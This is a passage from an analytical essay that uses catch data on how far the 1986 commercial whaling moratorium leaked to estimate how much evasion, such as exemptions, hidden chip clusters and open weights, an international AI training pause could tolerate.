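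Members could not deny an outsider the models whose weights are already public, because anyone can download and copy them. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above the Strict Threshold by mid-2025, and say that nobody could feasibly stop people from using the many with public weights. The draft's limit on post-training is meant to prevent only large modifications. A country outside the agreement could use whatever chips it had kept to train the best open model further.

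In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Anthropic could do this because it had not published the weights. If it had, the order would have stopped only Anthropic's own service, and anyone with a copy could have kept running the models.

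Open weights also reduce what members can offer. Scher and colleagues want access to AI to be one of the rewards for joining, but a government can already download a good model for free. It would still need chips from the members to run the model for a whole population. The reward for joining shrinks further with each stronger model developers release before an agreement begins. Scher and colleagues list common standards with China for open weights among the steps governments could take now, though they frame these around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A standard meant to protect a later pause would also have to cover models that are useful for AI research.

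## How much leaked, and how much an AI pause could bear

One way to measure how much the whaling moratorium leaked is to divide the number of whales killed each year under the ban by the number killed each year before it. This leak rate ranges from 2% to 12%, depending largely on which earlier year is used, because whaling shrank so much before 1986.

### Catches before the ban

The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics, a Norwegian office, published the world's reported catches from 1930 to 1984. It listed minke whales in a separate table with dolphins and other small species, so the full catch is the sum of two tables. Each year's figure below includes the Antarctic season that ended that year.

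| Year | Minke whales | Other large whales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 11,662 | 31,905 | 43,567 |
| 1976 | 10,199 | 22,049 | 32,248 |
| 1979 | 9,948 | 10,668 | 20,616 |
| 1980 | 11,828 | 3,542 | 15,370 |
| 1983 | 10,138 | 1,683 | 11,821 |

These are official figures. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that the Soviet Union left 178,811 whales out of its reports, but the large-scale cheating had mostly stopped by 1974.

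The number of whales killed each year fell sharply in the two decades before the ban. Whalers killed about 70,000 a year in the 1960s, by the estimates in the Environmental Investigation Agency and Animal Welfare Institute's *Commercial whaling* (2018). Reported catches averaged 39,000 a year from 1974 to 1976, and the catch was under 14,000 in 1982, when the Commission's members voted on the ban. A joint statement by about thirty conservation groups, published by OceanCare, says commercial whalers killed around 38,000 a year in the decades before the ban. That is about right for the mid-1970s, but too low for the 1960s and much too high for the years just before the ban.

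### Catches since 1986, by route

The totals below combine the International Whaling Commission's yearly entries from the 1985/86 season to 2022. They include whales that crews killed but lost, but not whales that died by accident in fishing nets.

| Route | Whales killed | Share of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | 27,702 | 57% |
| Special permit | 18,557 | 38% |
| Reservation | 1,454 | 3% |
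| Outside the treaty (Japan from July 2019) | 1,136 | 2% |
| Total leak | 48,849 | 100% |
| Subsistence | 12,558 | Not counted |

Subsistence hunts do not count as a leak here because the Moratorium never restricted them. The table also omits roughly 680 whales killed by villagers in Indonesia and Canada, which are not members, and about 170 killed illegally, nearly all in South Korea.

Campaigners often give a lower total. The Environmental Investigation Agency and Animal Welfare Institute counted 38,539 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland between 1986 and August 2018. Their count agrees with the Commission's entries for those countries, allowing for the unfinished 2018 season, but it leaves out the 6,056 whales that Soviet fleets killed under their objection and the 69 killed in South Korea under permit.

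Compared with the figure of 38,000 a year, this total suggests that three countries took more than thirty years to kill as many whales as the world killed in one year in the mid-1970s. At the 1983 rate, the world would have needed more than three years to kill that many.

The leak also varied widely over time. Whalers killed 12,612 of the 48,849 whales, about a quarter, by the end of 1987, while Japan and the Soviet Union were still running Antarctic fleets under objection. The yearly number then fell to 288 in 1991. By 2005 it had risen to 1,921, because Norway had resumed commercial whaling and Japan had expanded its permits. A review of the Moratorium after five years would have found a leak that looked small and was shrinking.

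The leak averaged about 1,320 whales a year over the 37 years. The table divides that number by different earlier catches. The last row leaves out about 430 whales that hunters in Greenland, Alaska and the Soviet Far East killed in 1983, so that the leak and the earlier catch both exclude subsistence whaling.

| Earlier catch | Whales a year | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the 1960s | 70,300 | 1.9% |
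| The conservation groups' figure | 38,000 | 3.5% |
| Average for 1974 to 1983 | 24,300 | 5.4% |
| 1983, without subsistence | 11,400 | 11.6% |

The last row is the fairest test of the Moratorium, because it compares the catch with the industry that the ban stopped. By that measure, the leak rate was 2.5% in 1991, 17% in 2005 and 9% in 2022. Using the 1960s as the baseline credits the ban with twenty years of decline that came before it.

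### How much of the fall did the ban cause?

About three-quarters of the fall in catches since 1974 had happened by 1983. Whalers had depleted the stocks, and regulations and consumer tastes had changed, as Mongabay (2026) notes. Over the same nine years, the number of catcher boats fell from 166 to 23 and whale oil production fell by 95%.

Earlier, narrower rules were probably responsible for much of this. The Commission banned the hunting of blue whales and humpbacks in 1966 and of fin whales in the Southern Hemisphere in 1976. In 1979 it banned factory ships for every species except minke whales. The catch of other large whales fell by two-thirds the next year, from 10,668 to 3,542.

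Minke whaling had not declined. Whalers killed about 10,000 minkes a year throughout the decade, and in the 1982/83 season the Southern Hemisphere fleets took their full quota of 7,072. Fleets that fill a quota would usually take more if they could, so the ban, not a lack of buyers, ended most minke whaling in the late 1980s.

Demand might have fallen later even without the Moratorium. Norway is the best available test, because it has set its own quotas since 1993 and its whalers now catch far fewer whales than those quotas allow. They killed 1,869 minkes in 1983 and 581 in 2022, a fall of 69%. The test is imperfect because the ban on international trade in whale products, which followed from the Moratorium, also kept Norwegian whalers from selling abroad.

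The table shows estimates of how many whales the ban spared from 1986 to 2022 under three assumptions about what whalers would otherwise have done. Each estimate subtracts the 49,000 whales they did kill.

| Assumed commercial catch without the ban | Total killed | Spared by the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 11,400 a year | 422,000 | 373,000 |
| Falls steadily by 69%, as Norway's did | 276,000 | 227,000 |
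| Keeps falling 13.5% a year, as total catches did from 1974 to 1983 | 54,000 | 5,000 |

The last row, in which the ban achieves almost nothing, is hard to believe because the earlier decline was entirely in whaling of the larger species, and little of that whaling remained by 1983. The other two rows support OceanCare's claim that the ban saved hundreds of thousands of whales. Most of them were minkes, which were not the species closest to extinction.

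An AI pause would have to stop an industry that is growing very fast, whereas the whaling ban finished off one that was already shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. If it worked, a pause would therefore prevent much more than the Moratorium did, but developers would also have much more to gain from any gap in it.

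### Recovery, and the case for closing the Commission

Some whale populations have grown a great deal. IFAW's *Commercial Whaling Opposition* reports that Antarctic blue whales fell from about 250,000 to a few hundred, and that the Commission now estimates more than 2,000. That is still under 1% of the original number.

Blue whales and humpbacks had been protected for twenty years when the Moratorium took effect, although Soviet fleets ignored that protection for some of the time. By 1983 the world's reported catch included only 277 fin whales, 100 sei whales and 414 sperm whales. The Moratorium stopped those remaining hunts and has kept later majorities from reopening them as stocks grew. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency gave it too much credit when she told Mongabay that it "literally saved the great whales from extinction".

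Whale numbers also change for reasons unrelated to whaling. A survey off Iceland in 2007 found fewer than half as many minke whales as one in 2001, and a 2009 survey found fewer still. Icelandic whalers had killed only about 200 minkes in the five years to 2007. The Environmental Investigation Agency and Animal Welfare Institute suggest that the whales' prey, such as sandeel and capelin, may have moved or declined.

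Bridgewater and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in August 2024, called for ending the Whaling Convention and closing the Commission. They wrote that it had "so little to show" for four decades of work. In their view, the main threats to whales are now ship strikes, pollution and climate change, and other treaties could take over the remaining work.

The catch figures give them some support. Commercial whalers killed 999 whales in 2022, while a Commission spokeswoman told Mongabay that fishing gear kills more than 300,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises every year. Most of those animals belong to small species, but the Commission may well be neglecting a larger problem by spending its meetings arguing over the Moratorium.

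In the statement from OceanCare, the conservation groups replied that no other treaty could take over the ban. The trade treaty CITES cannot regulate hunting. The convention on migratory species forbids killing endangered whales, but Iceland, Japan, Russia and the United States are not parties to it. Denmark's membership excludes Greenland, and Norway has reservations for several whale species. Without the Moratorium, CITES members might also allow trade in whale products again. The reply is strong because nearly all present whaling would fall outside the replacement.

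The groups were less convincing about the 2014 court ruling. Bridgewater and colleagues had said it had "no discernible impact on whale conservation", and the groups answered that "many thousands" of additional whales now swim in the Antarctic. If Japan would otherwise have kept killing about 435 whales a year there, its average under the programme that the court stopped, then the smaller catches after the ruling and Japan's later departure had spared about 3,000 whales by the time of the exchange. The total reaches 7,000 only if Japan would have met its target of 850 minkes every year, which it had managed just once. The ruling was also only one of several reasons Japan left.

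Both sides were judging the Commission by what would happen without it. A successful AI pause would face the same argument. After some years without a disaster, some people would conclude that the pause had worked and others that it had never been needed, and no one could observe what would have happened without the pause.

### Why a small leak can matter more for AI

Whales kept most of the benefit of the ban despite a leak of 12%, because the harm from whaling is the sum of the catches. For AI, the harm depends much more on the largest training run. Suppose the members of a pause own ten million H100-equivalents between them, and one government gets an exemption for 10,000. That is a leak of 0.1%, measured the same way as whaling.

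An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the top speed when they estimate the cost of training runs. Assuming 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic halves the time a small cluster needs.

| Cluster | Running time | Training computation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold |
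| 10,000 H100s | 30 days | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

In one month, a thousandth of the members' chips could therefore complete a run 26 times the size of the largest permitted one. The government could then copy the model to its other chips.

Such a run would not necessarily be a disaster. By 2025, developers had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, so a run somewhat above the Strict Threshold would use up part of a safety margin. The leak would be much more serious if the developer also had better training methods than anyone had in 2025.

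Scher and colleagues say their draft must go further than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids members to help others acquire nuclear weapons, because a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

How much a leak matters depends on how dangerous each run is. Suppose developers would otherwise carry out 100 of the forbidden runs a year, and the pause stops 90 of them. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year if every run carries the same independent risk.

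| Risk from each run | With 100 runs | With 10 runs | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 1% | 63% | 9.6% | 85% |
| 5% | 99% | 40% | 60% |
| 20% | Almost certain | 89% | 11% |

If each run is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, an AI pause works like the whaling ban, and stopping 90 of 100 runs removes about 90% of the risk. But if each run is quite likely to cause one, the remaining ten are nearly as dangerous as the full hundred. The people who most want a pause tend to believe something closer to the second case, so they have the most reason to insist on a treaty without gaps. Someone who thinks the risk per run is small could accept a fair number of exemptions in return for more members.

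Real runs also differ in size. Obtaining an exemption or hiding a data centre takes effort, so a government that does either probably wants to train something large. The ten runs that escape would then be more dangerous than the average run among the hundred, and the pause would do less good than the table suggests.

### How a fixed threshold loosens

A fixed threshold loosens at the rate training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly rate, taken from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a fixed threshold permits 27 times (3 × 3 × 3) as much effective training after three years. A lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a model about as capable as one the exempt cluster could train in a month today.

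A fixed limit on the size of unmonitored clusters would loosen just as fast. Scher and colleagues point out that the limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep the same control. After three years, a single H100 could do more than 16 can do today. If the trend continued, even consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

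The threefold estimate predates the AI agents that now do a growing share of research at the leading laboratories, so the rate may be higher now. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly improvement | Effective loosening after three years | H100s that match 16 today | Years until a 10^24 run matches 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 times | 2 | 6.6 |
| Threefold | 27 times | 0.6 | 4.2 |
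| Fivefold | 125 times | 0.13 | 2.9 |
| Tenfold | 1,000 times | 0.016 | 2.0 |

At a tenfold rate, the MIRI draft's reviews, held every three years, would come too late. The Technical Body would have to lower the threshold several times between reviews, and Washington and Beijing must both consent to every lasting cut.

Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues worry most about a sudden jump, because a steady threefold improvement would at least give inspectors warning that the threshold was becoming too loose. A different approach to AI that needed few chips would make the threshold almost irrelevant.

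The draft's ban on research into better training methods is supposed to slow this, but the ban could leak too. If progress continued at a quarter of its usual rate, the threshold would loosen by a factor of about 2.3 in three years and 16 in ten. A research leak of constant size therefore does more harm the longer the pause lasts.

### Is a leaky pause still worth having?

Not everyone who favours a pause thinks it has to be watertight. A pause that fails after some years still gives researchers those years. Scher and colleagues themselves say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, though they doubt it would be enough.

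A rough calculation shows how much time a leaky pause might gain. Suppose the largest training runs use 10^26 FLOP when the pause begins. Without a pause, training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of 13.5 a year. With the pause, one hidden project keeps training on 10,000 H100s for a month at a time, which limits each run to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The project can then improve its models only through better algorithms. The table gives the time until somebody can train a dangerous model.

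| Computation a dangerous model would need with today's methods | No pause | Leaky pause, algorithms improve threefold a year | Leaky pause, algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 0.9 years | 3.3 years | 9 years |
| 10^29 FLOP | 2.7 years | 7.5 years | 20 years |

Even with a serious leak, the pause gains two to seventeen years in these examples. Joe Carlsmith estimates that an extra year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. To be worthwhile, a gain of 2.4 years, the smallest in the table, would have to lower that risk by about 0.2 to 2.4 points in total. That seems achievable if safety researchers can keep working during the pause.

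The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improved tenfold a year despite the research ban, the hidden project could train the 10^27 model in 1.6 years, and the pause would gain only about one year. The project could also save time by building on a stolen or openly published frontier model. But a hidden team cut off from the field might make slower progress than the table assumes.

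The strongest objection to this view is that a leaky pause would change who develops more powerful AI first. Without a pause, it would probably be one of a few well-known companies, watched to some extent by regulators and outside evaluators. Under a leaky pause, it would be a team willing to break or bend the rules, working in secret and afraid of discovery, with little reason to take its time over safety. The extra years might still be worth this, but they wouldn't automatically reduce the danger.

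How large a leak a pause could withstand therefore depends on the type of leak. Many extra runs just above the Monitored Threshold would do little harm, even if they added up to a large share of all training. One hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take some years off the pause but not make it pointless, as long as the research ban mostly held. A hidden or exempt cluster of a million chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in about twelve days, and the pause would then have gained nothing.

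Scher and colleagues considered a stricter design in which members would scrap their AI chips and the factories that make them, so a country attempting such a breakout might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they accept that this requires fast detection and enforcement.

A leak can also end a pause by changing what other governments do. No country resumed whaling because Norway did, since doing so would have gained it nothing. But Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who suspected a secret AI project might have to weigh the danger of letting it continue against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They might abandon the agreement on suspicion alone, in which case a false suspicion would do as much damage as a real leak.
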